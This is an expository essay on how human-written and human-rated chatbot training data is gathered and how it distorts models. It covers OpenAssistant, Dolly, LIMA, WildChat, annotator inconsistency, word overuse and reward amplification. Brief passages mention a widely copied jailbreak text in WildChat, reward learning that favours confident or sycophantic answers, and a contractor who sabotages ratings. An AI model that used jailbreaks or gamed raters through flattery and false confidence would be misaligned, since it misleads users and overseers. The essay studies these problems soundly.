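OpenAssistant was a volunteer project to build and publish the kind of training data that AI companies usually keep private. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 people took part. They wrote prompts, answered other people's prompts in the role of the assistant, and ranked the answers. The published collection has 161,443 messages in 35 languages, and a model wrote about 5% of the messages.

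The work was unpaid but otherwise much like an annotation job. Under the guidelines, people playing the assistant were supposed to check their facts, warn about the risks of medical or legal advice, and give at least two common viewpoints when asked for an opinion. Prompts were supposed to reflect real needs, but the guidelines prohibited typos, which real users often make.

Volunteers earned points for each task, and much of the reward for an answer depended on how other volunteers ranked it. The guidelines asked for concise answers and told people not to rank by length, but the page for writing answers had a progress bar to encourage longer ones. The answers average 212 tokens, while those from InstructGPT's paid annotators have medians of 18 and 39. The size of the gap means little, because an average can be much higher than a median and the prompts differed. But the lack of pay clearly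 didn't make people answer as briefly as they would in conversation.

Volunteers also took shortcuts. Some pasted in answers from ChatGPT, so the organisers banned those they caught and searched for phrases such as "as a large language model". These volunteers weren't paid, but they may have done it to earn points. Writing a prompt takes less work than answering one, and volunteers wrote so many prompts that the organisers held a lottery to decide which would get answers. At publication, 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations were single prompts still in the lottery.

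Employees of Databricks, a software company, wrote a dataset called Dolly in March and April 2023. According to SiliconANGLE's *Databricks releases Dolly 2.0, an open-source AI like ChatGPT for commercial use* (2023), the company held a contest among its 5,000 employees, who produced about 15,000 pairs of prompts and answers. They received their salaries but earned nothing per item. According to the dataset's description on DagsHub, the tasks fell into eight categories, seven of them taken from the InstructGPT paper, and contributors could use no website except Wikipedia.

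Databricks called the results "natural, expressive" in its announcement, which Stephen's Lighthouse partly reposted in *Free Dolly*. But an employee who made up a request to fit a category didn't need the answer any more than InstructGPT's annotators did. One advantage is that the employees wrote only about three pairs each on average, which left little time for boredom or for one person's habits to dominate. In OpenAssistant, by contrast, a few very active volunteers wrote a large share of the messages.

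### Answers that people had already posted

People who answer questions on a forum write for someone who asked, and their reward is votes and a reputation. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) took 750 of the 1,000 training examples in *LIMA* from community sites: 400 from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, and 150 from a Reddit community for short fiction.

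They then made the answers sound more like an assistant's. From Stack Exchange, they took only top answers with a score of at least 10 and between 1,200 and 4,096 characters. They also removed any answer that used "I" or "my" or mentioned another answer. A reply of "I wouldn't" to the question about rice left out overnight would have been excluded for being too short and for using "I". They selected Reddit answers by hand because the most popular ones were often jokes.

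Zhou and colleagues trained one small model on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers and another on 2,000 unfiltered ones, then had ChatGPT grade the models' helpfulness from 1 to 6. The model trained on filtered answers scored half a point higher. The filters removed unpopular answers as well as personal ones, so the result doesn't show how much the change in style helped. A model trained on filtered Stack Exchange data also did better than one trained on wikiHow. The researchers think this is because Stack Exchange's questions are more varied, but acknowledge that the sites differ in other ways.

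Zhou and colleagues wrote another 200 answers themselves. Many of these acknowledge the question before answering it, because early tests suggested that a consistent format improved the model. An opening that looks like padding from a hurried annotator can therefore be deliberate.

### What people ask a chatbot for themselves

Chat logs record requests that people made for their own purposes. For Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, the incentive was free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without an account, for anyone who agreed to the publication of their conversations. In just over a year, the researchers collected 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 internet addresses. LMSYS-Chat-1M is a similar collection of conversations with 25 models. Zhao and colleagues compared these logs with the two datasets that people wrote for training:

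| Dataset | Average prompt, tokens | Average answer, tokens | User messages flagged as toxic | Who wrote the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 110 | 91 | 0.00% | Employees |
| OpenAssistant | 33 | 212 | 0.53% | Mostly volunteers |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 70 | 216 | 3.08% | Models |
| WildChat | 296 | 441 | 6.05% | Models |

Real requests can be long. WildChat's average message length is high partly because some messages are very long, presumably because people pasted in whole documents. In a sample of its English conversations, 62% began with a request for help with writing, including fiction. Most of the flagged messages were sexual. OpenAssistant's guidelines discouraged requests that an assistant would have to refuse, and its moderators deleted offensive messages, so its low figure for flagged messages is due to the rules at least as much as to the people who contributed.

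WildChat's prompts were also more varied. When Zhao and colleagues mapped 10,000 prompts from each dataset by meaning, WildChat's covered almost everything the others did, and more. But unpaid users repeat themselves too. One text for getting around the chatbot's restrictions appears 3,903 times, sent by only 211 users, who had copied it from the internet because it often worked.

These users don't represent everyone who uses a chatbot. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that free, anonymous access may have attracted people with less money, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people who wanted explicit material. It also cites evidence that heavy users account for a larger share of WildChat than of a random sample of Microsoft Copilot conversations. The two chat logs also differ in topic. *WildVis* (2024) found a cluster of requests for image-generator prompts in WildChat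 and one about chemistry in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A later version of WildChat, with conversations up to July 2025, has sudden spikes in traffic. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only the conversations from before September 2024, to avoid most of the activity that doesn't look like conversation.

Writing without pay does not make people careful either. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) studied conversations between members of the public and Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. About 30% of participants sent toxic messages or tried to provoke the chatbot. Crowdworkers, who were judging whether each message was good rather than whether it was typical, rated 66% of the people's messages as good, compared with 83% of the chatbot's. Even in ordinary conversations, the figures were 75% and 86%. One of the most common faults was ignoring what the chatbot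 had just said, which is understandable when someone is chatting to a machine for fun.

### The same game with and without pay

The closest comparison of paid and unpaid writing comes from LIGHT, a fantasy role-playing game in which two characters talk to each other. Researchers first paid 1,052 Mechanical Turk workers to write the dialogue. Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues then put a free version online, where 13,188 players wrote 230,992 messages to a model (*Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, 2020).

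The players' messages were about a third shorter than the workers'. Pay may have made the workers wordier, but other crowdsourced dialogues show how much length depends on the task. Messages in PersonaChat, in which people chat as an assigned character, averaged the same length as the players'. Those in Wizard of Wikipedia, in which people discuss a topic using an encyclopedia, were about two-thirds longer.

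The players' setting differed from the workers' in more than pay. The workers wrote both sides of the dialogue, while the players talked with a model. After each message, another model gave the player up to five stars based on how likely the message was in context, and the stars counted towards badges and a leaderboard. An original line could therefore earn fewer stars than a predictable one.

Adding the players' messages to the training data improved the models on both the players' and the workers' dialogues. Per message, the players' writing also did more than the workers' to keep people playing, and it cost a fifth as much to collect. These results are a good reason to collect data where people will use the model, but they are weak evidence about the effect of pay. The players' messages came from the same game in which the researchers tested the models, so they would probably have had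 an advantage even if the players had been paid.

The people also differed, since the workers had come to earn money and the players had responded to advertisements for a game. The same difficulty affects every dataset here. In a survey of 270 OpenAssistant volunteers, 89% identified as male, and the median age was 26. In *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (Tech Brew, 2023), Databricks' chief executive said the company's staff were mostly men, with "very few doctors, very few musicians". If either group's answers read like a software manual, the writers' backgrounds could be the reason.

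None of these projects randomly assigned pay, so they can't show how large its effect is. They do show that several supposed effects of pay can occur without it, including invented requests, long answers, pasted chatbot text and writing aimed at a score. The style of an answer seems to depend more on the task than on the money. Volunteers given guidelines for an assistant wrote like one, and the paid writers for NatCS came closer to ordinary talk when their instructions asked for it. Pay may matter more for speed and effort, and at Weibo it greatly increased the number of notes.

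### Real questions still need answers

In a role-playing game, the model and the players have the same task, so the model can learn by imitating the players' lines directly. People who use an assistant mostly give it instructions and, as Xu and colleagues point out, don't want instructions back, so the assistant can't learn by imitating their messages.

The answers in a chat log can't fill the gap either, because a model wrote them. Fine-tuning on WildChat as it stands is like hiring annotators who copy every answer from a chatbot, and the model learns from people only what to expect in a prompt. The result can still be useful. A 7-billion-parameter model that Zhao and colleagues trained this way scored 6.35 out of 10 on a test graded by GPT-4, slightly above the 6.26 scored by Meta's Llama 2 chat model of the same size.

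Developers can keep the real prompts and replace the answers. Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) did this in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*. They took about 454,000 opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M and had newer models answer them. They compared the result with Magpie, a group of datasets in which models write the prompts too. In one comparison, both datasets had 200,000 examples, with answers written by the same model. A small Llama model scored 6.50 after training on the human prompts and 5.82 after training on Magpie's. This is good evidence that real prompts are valuable in themselves, although Magpie did better with one of the four base models in the main tests.

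Even real prompts may be heavily filtered. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, pooled 1.92 million conversations from seven datasets, including Dolly, OpenAssistant and WildChat. They discarded the answers, removed duplicates, and kept only the 29,000 opening prompts that a model gave full marks for qualities such as specificity and problem-solving. Vague questions, which people often ask, were unlikely to be kept.

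A third option is to pay people to judge answers to real prompts. Cox describes OpenAI contractors who do this for ChatGPT, and Anthropic has confirmed that it also uses human review. The contractors sometimes see a summary of the user's earlier requests, but they still have to guess what the user wanted. Some of the prompts ask ChatGPT to keep the conversation to itself, so their writers probably didn't expect a human reader. That makes the prompts better evidence of private use than those in WildChat, whose users had agreed to publication, but showing them to contractors is also a serious privacy problem.

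### Checking users who judge their own answers

The person who asked a question is often the best judge of the answer. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers and asks which they prefer, but users have no particular reason to read both. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, explain why the usual checks on annotators don't work here. A company can't insert test questions with known answers into a user's own requests or make the user judge the same pair twice, and experts can't review every unique prompt.

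Their solution is to take one answer from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. Let μ be the share of comparisons in which a careful user would prefer the stronger model's answer, and let η, the user's attentiveness, again be the chance that they choose carefully and not at random. The chance that the user picks the stronger model's answer is then

½ + η · (μ − ½)

If μ is 74%, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time, a half-attentive user 62%, and one who chooses at random 50%. If both answers come from the same model, μ is 50% and every user scores 50%, however attentive, so the choices can't be used to measure attentiveness.

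The company also needs to know μ. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time would be fully attentive if μ is 60%, but only 20% attentive if μ is 100%. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ by having experts judge a few dozen examples. Individual scores are also noisy. A user choosing at random has about a 6% chance of picking the stronger model at least 31 times out of 50. Their method therefore pools information across users. It starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies among them, uses that to estimate each person's attentiveness, revises the guess, and repeats until the estimates settle.

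Cai and Li tested this on simulated users, typically 400 who made 50 choices each. A reward model made the careful choices. The researchers trained a model on all the choices and compared its answers with the original model's. When μ was 74%, removing the users who seemed least attentive raised the trained model's win rate from 60% to 64%. When users chose between two answers from the same model, the win rate stayed at 59%.

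Simulated users who share one reward model can't have unusual tastes the way real users can. A real user who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look careless, and so would one whose questions are so easy that both models answer them well. Cai and Li suggest grouping users by the kinds of questions they ask, which would help with easy questions but not with unusual tastes. They also suggest rewarding attentive users with credit points or badges, which would give users a reason to choose whichever answer they thought most people would prefer.

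## Whether a paid choice between two answers records a preference

Cai and Li's method assumes that a careful user always has a preference, so the company only has to work out who was careful. Training on comparisons relies on much the same assumption about annotators. But someone who reads both answers closely may still have no preference, or may choose differently next week, and the dataset will record their choice the same way it records a firm preference.

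### From choices to scores

A reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score, r(x, y). To learn the scores from comparisons, developers usually use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)])

If the two scores are equal, the formula predicts that annotators will split evenly. It predicts that 73% will choose the higher-scoring answer if the gap is 1, and 88% if the gap is 2. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer). If 80% of annotators choose A, the best-fitting gap is the log-odds of that choice, ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39.

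The formula allows for inconsistency, since it predicts only how often people will choose A. But it assumes that each answer has a single score, which all annotators share, and that they depart from it only by chance. Under this assumption, annotators who choose at random do limited harm. If 30% of them do so, a gap of 2 between two answers' scores shrinks to about 1.2, but the same answer still scores higher. An influence that sways many annotators in the same direction does more harm. If an impressive word wins votes, the reward model will learn to give higher scores to answers that contain it.

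### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether responses are preferences before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of response and give examples from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. In each example, one person gave the same answer different scores.

| Kind of response | Where it comes from | Example | Test |
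|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no opinion | A friendly reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | Ask again later |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a judgment on the spot from whatever comes to mind | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | Reword the item without changing its meaning |
| Measurement artifact | The person misreads the item or misunderstands the task | A reply that only repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 | Change the order; look for high scores on obvious failures |
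| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, though perhaps not a settled one | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | Check that the view survives the other tests and fits related answers |

They advise developers to discard non-attitudes or give them less weight, collect constructed preferences more carefully, fix the task that produced the artifacts, and train on genuine preferences.

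Constructed preferences are the hardest to deal with because they contain some information. The annotator could reasonably see the reply about Kanye West as either balanced or evasive, and may have thought of a different word each time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a developer can reasonably use. They object to treating that preference the same way as a score for "Hello" or a choice that depends on the wording.

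The tests also overlap, since a person who changes a score after a week may never have had an opinion or may have formed a new one. The researchers decided between these explanations by considering whether anyone could plausibly care about the content. No repeat test can detect annotators who understand the question differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each can still answer with perfect consistency.

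### Asking the same person again

Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency in PRISM by counting how often one person scored two nearly identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. They report 136 such cases among 683 pairs (20%), but in an appendix that uses the same similarity cut-off they report 24,138 among 43,933 pairs (55%), so the overall rate is uncertain.

They then narrowed the 136 cases to 44 in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. We can't infer from these figures how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset, because the researchers selected only inconsistent scores. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, which is unsurprising because the classification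 depends on whether anyone could care about the content.

The second dataset tests the effect of wording. For *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues paid people on Prolific $15 an hour to rate how harmful it would be for a chatbot to answer each of 150 requests. They excluded eight people who failed attention checks, leaving 100. These annotators easily recognised clear cases, rating plainly harmful requests 92 out of 100 on average and plainly harmless ones 6.6.

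Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar requests in this dataset and judged that the requests in three of the pairs asked for the same thing in different words. For those three pairs, 71% of annotators' paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

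Whether such differences matter for training depends on whether they cancel out when ratings are averaged. In a pair about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of annotators changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the averages for the two versions were almost the same, at 48.2 and 49.3. For the reactor pair, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, so hiring more annotators would only have given a more precise estimate of the wording's effect. The two reactor requests may not have been equivalent, however. One mentioned ignoring alarms and the other maximising power output, which may sound less like sabotage, and a single researcher decided which pairs had the same meaning.

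PRISM and PluriHarms contain ratings, whereas reward models usually learn from choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test that is closer to what developers collect. People on Prolific compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, and ten of them judged some of the same pairs again three days later. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer "much better", but 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The 59% is based on only 29 pairs, so it could easily be wrong by 15 points.

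These people were judging answers to their own questions, so they had more reason to care than most annotators do. Even so, someone who picks the same answer 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, will repeat a choice with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, so a 68% repeat rate doesn't mean that a third of the choices were meaningless. The Bradley–Terry formula can represent that kind of wavering, but the retest can't show whether people wavered because the answers were close or because something irrelevant had caught their attention.

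### Does filtering remove noise or people?

One response to inconsistency is to drop the most inconsistent annotators. To see how this would affect the PluriHarms ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme by the variance expected from the same number of ratings drawn at random from all of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary about as much within the theme as they do overall.

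Annotators with below-median ratios rated requests as more harmful than the others did, by an average of 13.19 points on the 100-point scale. This is the gap between the two halves, though the paper's abstract describes it as the shift that filtering causes. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half as much, 6.6 points.

Li and colleagues also simulated panels of five annotators, calling a request harmful if most of the panel rated it above the midpoint. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of only the more consistent annotators gave a different verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11.3%. The paper reports that filtering flips 18.6% of verdicts, but that figure appears to include the 11 requests where panels of the less consistent annotators differed, since the two counts add up to 18.7%. Filtering would probably change a smaller share of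 verdicts in an ordinary dataset, because the researchers deliberately chose many borderline requests.

Even the smaller figures would be troubling if the filter removed people for their opinions, and the ratio can't rule this out. A single theme in PluriHarms can include both harmless and dangerous requests, because the researchers generated versions of each request that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful. An annotator who gives 10 to a question about avoiding self-harm and 95 to a request for methods of self-harm will have a high variance for a good reason, while one who gives 90 to everything on the subject will look consistent. This could also explain why the "consistent" annotators saw more harm, since people who judge by topic will rate some harmless questions as harmful.

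The filter would remove a disproportionate number of annotators who think fewer requests are harmful, but checking annotators' backgrounds wouldn't reveal this. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so the filter would probably leave a similar mix of people by age, income and politics. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal annotators rated requests as less harmful, but traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings.

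A filter is easier to defend if it removes people for mistakes that don't depend on their values, such as giving a high score to a reply that merely repeats the question. Ghafouri and colleagues haven't tested whether filtering by their ratio produces a better reward model.

### A slight lean towards certain words

Chatbots use some words, such as "delve" and "intricate", far more often than people do. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tested whether annotators' choices could be partly responsible. They first had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue nearly 10,000 medical abstracts. One version had only been pretrained, while the other had also been trained on human feedback. The second used "underscore" about 29 times as often as the first, and "nuanced" about 84 times as often.

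The researchers then had Llama write many versions of 50 abstracts, and discarded any version containing "delve" or other notorious chatbot words. From the rest, they chose 30 pairs of about the same length that differed most in how many of the model's favoured words they contained. They recruited 400 people through Prolific, at an average of $15 an hour, from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because AI companies often hire annotators there. They asked each person to choose between the two versions of 20 abstracts.

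Juzek and Ward excluded nearly half the participants from their results. They dropped 158 for failing attention items, which had an instruction in the middle of an abstract to click a particular button, and another 29 for finishing too few items or answering too fast. This left 4,039 of a possible 8,000 ratings, in which participants chose the version with more of the model's favoured words 52.4% of the time.

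The evidence for this lean is weaker than it first appears. The main statistical test gave a clearly significant result, but it treated all 4,039 ratings as independent, even though each person contributed about 19. The study also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between abstracts. This model's estimate is also 52.4%, but the reported significance is for its difference from zero rather than from 50%. The estimate is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, which would not normally count as significant.

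"Nuanced", the word whose use had increased most, also fits the explanation badly. People chose the version with more favoured words only 46.6% of the time when it included "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off. If so, annotators who worked before the word became associated with chatbots might have reacted differently.

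It's also unclear whether filtering made the experiment more or less like real annotation. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, paid 300 people on Prolific $3 each to compare ten pairs of chatbot answers. The researchers blurred the text except where the person pointed the mouse, so they could record what each person read. People often decided before reaching the end. They skipped an average of 22 words in the answer they rejected and 16 in the one they chose, mostly towards the end. People who agreed with each other had read about the same share of the words as those who disagreed.

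Skimming therefore seems to be an ordinary part of comparing answers for pay. An instruction hidden in the middle of a dense abstract will exclude many people who skim, and Juzek and Ward suggest that these people may treat certain words as a sign of quality. If annotators at data companies also skim and judge this way, the participants Juzek and Ward dropped may have resembled those annotators more closely than the participants they kept, and may have favored those words more strongly.

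Juzek and Ward leave open whether the lean comes from the task or from the annotators' age, location or dialect. They offered everyone the same pay, so the experiment can't show whether pay contributed. Researchers could separate the effect of the task from that of the annotators' backgrounds by giving the same pairs of answers to people from several countries and telling a random half of each group to imagine they were reading for their own work.

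### How training enlarges a small lean

A lean of 2.4 percentage points towards those words can matter when a model is trained against a reward model, because this training pushes the model towards whatever scores highest. A model that learned only to imitate annotators' choices would favour those words 52.4% of the time, just as fine-tuning on demonstrations teaches a model to restate the question as often as annotators did.

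Developers limit this push with a penalty for moving away from the model's starting behaviour, π₀. If β is the weight of the penalty, the best possible result, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The method introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which Meta used for Llama 3, aims at the same result but trains on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. When we compare two answers to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels out, so training multiplies the odds of choosing A over B by e^(score gap / β).

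A 52.4% to 47.6% lean corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.524 / 0.476), or 0.096. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of e^0.96, or about 2.6. For a model that starts out equally likely to write either version, the results are:

| Penalty weight β | Factor by which the odds rise | Share of answers with the favoured words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 52.4% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 72% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 87% |

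This is an illustration, not an estimate of what happened to Llama. It assumes that the reward model learned the lean exactly, that no other difference between the two versions affected their scores, and that training reached its theoretical optimum. Juzek and Ward also chose pairs with an unusually strong contrast in wording, so the typical lean may be smaller. A factor of 2.6 is also far smaller than the 84-fold increase in "nuanced", a word their participants seemed to dislike.

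*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a more general rule. When training pressure is weak, a behaviour becomes more common if answers that contain it have a higher average reward than answers that don't. The size of the change also depends on p(1 − p), where p is how often the model already behaved that way, so the change is greatest for behaviour the model shows about half the time. In the example above, with a penalty weight of 0.1, a model that used the favoured wording in only 1% of its answers would end up using it in 2.6%, a rise of 1.6 points instead of 22.

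### Confident answers

A taste for confident answers can make a model less reliable, while one for particular words is mostly harmless. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to make models answer the same kinds of request in either an authoritative or a cautious tone. One group of crowdworkers rated the answers' overall quality, another looked for errors, and a third rated how assertive the answers sounded. The researchers carefully checked a sample themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

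Crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more of them when the answer sounded assertive. Ratings of quality and assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68. Better answers may also sound more confident, so the correlation alone doesn't show that confidence raised the quality ratings. The comparison with the researchers' own error checks is more convincing, although the researchers knew what they were testing.

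Attention checks probably wouldn't have prevented this. In a related experiment in the same study, when one of the two answers belonged to a different prompt, crowdworkers rated it lower over 97% of the time. They were attentive enough to notice this, but checking a date or a statistic takes more work than noticing how confident an answer sounds. Paying annotators to check facts, or giving them the evidence, would help more than excluding careless people.

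Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with human feedback, sounded more assertive than other models with the same quality ratings. They called this finding preliminary because the models differed in many other ways. All of these systems are now old, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, still lists the preference for fluent wrong answers among common errors in comparison data, and recommends fact-checking and expert labels.

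### Judging one reply at a time

The format of a comparison can also penalise a good reply, such as a clarifying question. A neighbour who hears that someone left rice out overnight may ask how warm the kitchen was. An annotator who compares that question with three sentences on food storage sees that only the second reply answers the prompt. The question goes unanswered, so the annotator never sees the better advice it could have led to.

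Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why chatbots often guess what an ambiguous request means, such as a question about football that could refer to either of two sports. They call this explanation speculation, and they didn't study annotators directly. They tested a different way of judging replies, in which the conversation continues for another turn before anyone decides which reply was better.

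The study used questions for which people had given several valid answers, and treated each answer as what one simulated user wanted. If the model asked a clarifying question, a second model replied as the user, and the first model then answered. A clarifying question was judged better than a direct reply only if it led to the right answer for more users, so the method didn't reward needless questions. Models trained on these judgments scored 4% to 5% higher than models trained on judgments of a single reply, on a measure of how well their answers matched what the users wanted.

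The users were simulated and the answers were only a few words long, so it's uncertain how much real annotators would gain from seeing the next turn. But the result shows that the same reply can win or lose depending on when the judge has to decide. An annotator who rejects the question about the kitchen may be attentive and firmly prefer complete answers, but a model trained on such choices would still be worse at finding out what people need.

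### Easy comparisons and shared errors

The best reply to these criticisms is that many comparisons are easy. If one answer is correct and the other is nonsense, almost everyone will choose the same one, and would do so again a week later. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this, and direct their criticism mainly at questions about values and at unfamiliar or ambiguous cases.

Agreement between judges varies with the subject. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of answers. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.50 on law and regulation and 0.35 on the arts.

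Some published agreement figures are much higher because the researchers removed disagreements first. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports a kappa of 0.89, weighted to give partial credit for near misses. The researchers collected three to five judgments of each pair, kept the three that were closest together, and discarded the pair if even those were far apart. The score therefore doesn't show how often annotators agreed before this selection, though the remaining data may well be good for training. The company that supplied the annotators may also have influenced their choices. Those hired through Scale AI tended to call one answer clearly better, while those hired through Translated, who judged the non-English conversations, more often called it slightly better. The researchers suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger verdicts, although the two groups also judged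 different prompts.

Averages over many people can be stable even when individuals are inconsistent. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked people to compare ways of placing advertisements in a chatbot's answers. When the researchers repeatedly split the judgments into random halves, both halves showed almost the same overall preferences (reliability of about 0.97). This is strong evidence that random errors cancelled out.

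But the two halves would also agree if all annotators shared a bias, such as a tendency to trust confident answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions could create such shared errors by putting many annotators in a similar state of mind, and that these errors would then affect the reward model. The argument is plausible for a large project on which everyone works to the same deadline. An experiment could test it by randomly assigning annotators to short or long shifts and comparing which answers they choose.

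Deliberately bad choices are easier to outvote, as long as few people make them. One contractor who has worked for several AI companies told Cox that they either "pay zero attention" and choose at random or pick the worst answer to sabotage the training. The contractor doubted this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating answers too.

A small share of bad annotators probably has little effect on the average. Suppose honest annotators choose the better answer 80% of the time. If 1% of annotators chose at random instead, the share would fall to 79.7%. If that 1% reversed every choice they would honestly have made, it would fall to 79.4%. Reversing choices lowers the share twice as much as choosing at random, and is harder to catch by asking the same question twice, since a saboteur can pick the worse answer both times. A gold question with an obvious answer would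 catch them, unless they recognised it and answered honestly.

Other annotators can outvote a saboteur only if they judge the same pairs. In the Helpful-Harmless dataset, from which de Langis and colleagues took their examples, only one person judged each pair. A sabotaged choice stays in such a dataset, and the reward model can correct for it only by learning from similar pairs that others judged honestly.

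## Whether a model that imitates paid writing inherits its distortions

Annotators take shortcuts, copy examples and write for reviewers. Whether a finished chatbot picks up the same habits depends on an argument with three premises:

1. A model that learns by imitation comes to write as the people behind its demonstrations wrote.
2. Those people wrote the demonstrations as a paid task.
3. The task and the pay changed their writing in ways that matter.

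If all three claims are true, the model reproduces the changes. Few people would deny that annotators write demonstrations for pay, although developers may now rely on such demonstrations less than they used to. The claims about imitation and about what matters are easier to dispute.

### How a common habit becomes a constant one

With enough demonstrations, training pulls the model's probabilities towards the annotators' frequencies. Whoever runs the model then chooses how to turn those probabilities into text. Sampling picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability, while greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. A setting called temperature, T, covers the range between them. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1.

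In the datasets that Parmar and colleagues examined, 59% of training items, on average, used the most frequent pattern from the instructions' examples. Suppose a model has learned to use such a pattern 59% of the time, and nothing in the prompt indicates when to use it:

| Temperature | Share of outputs with the pattern |
|---|---|
| 1 (plain sampling) | 59% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 97% |
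| 0 (greedy decoding) | 100% |

A model can repeat a habit in every answer even if the habit appears in only a minority of the answers it learned from. If 20% of those answers open with one phrase and no other phrase opens more than 10%, a model that always picks the most likely opening will use that phrase every time.

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives a similar example with photographs of female health workers. Two-thirds are nurses and one-third are doctors, but nobody could tell which from the pictures. A program that always gives the most likely label calls all of them nurses, while one that samples its labels keeps the share of nurses at two-thirds. The example depends on this lack of clues. If annotators instead ask for a name only when the passage calls for it, the model can learn when to ask, and greedy decoding will add little distortion.

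Chatbots usually sample with some randomness, so decoding is unlikely to explain all their repetitiveness. *B-score* (2025) found that GPT-4o, when asked for a random digit, always gave the same answer at temperature 0. At temperature 1.5, it still chose 7 about 40% of the time, when a fair choice would give 10%. The preference for 7 was already in the model's probabilities.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, checked whether fine-tuning itself makes a model's answers too uniform. They measured the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match:

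C = Σ p(answer)²

If a choice goes one way 59% of the time and the other way 41%, C is 0.59² + 0.41², or 0.52. If the model always made the same choice, its C would be 1. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between the model's C and people's C can't exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between people's answers and the model's. Fine-tuning works by lowering this divergence, so a model that gets close enough to the human distribution must also vary its answers about as much as people do.

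They then fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Before this training, three of the models typically gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four were typically within 10% of the human rate on every survey. With fewer examples, the model that started closest to the human rate rose to 2.2 times that rate on one survey before falling back.

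This supports the premise about imitation, at least for survey questions with fixed options. A chatbot's demonstrations cover a very wide range of open-ended requests, so a model trained on several thousand of them may be closer to the small-data case.

Training on comparisons isn't designed to match the human rate. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety but direct preference optimization reduced it. Afterwards, for 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions, all of a model's answers meant roughly the same thing. Skobelev and colleagues cite another study in which some model families lost the most variety during supervised fine-tuning, so the cause may differ between models.

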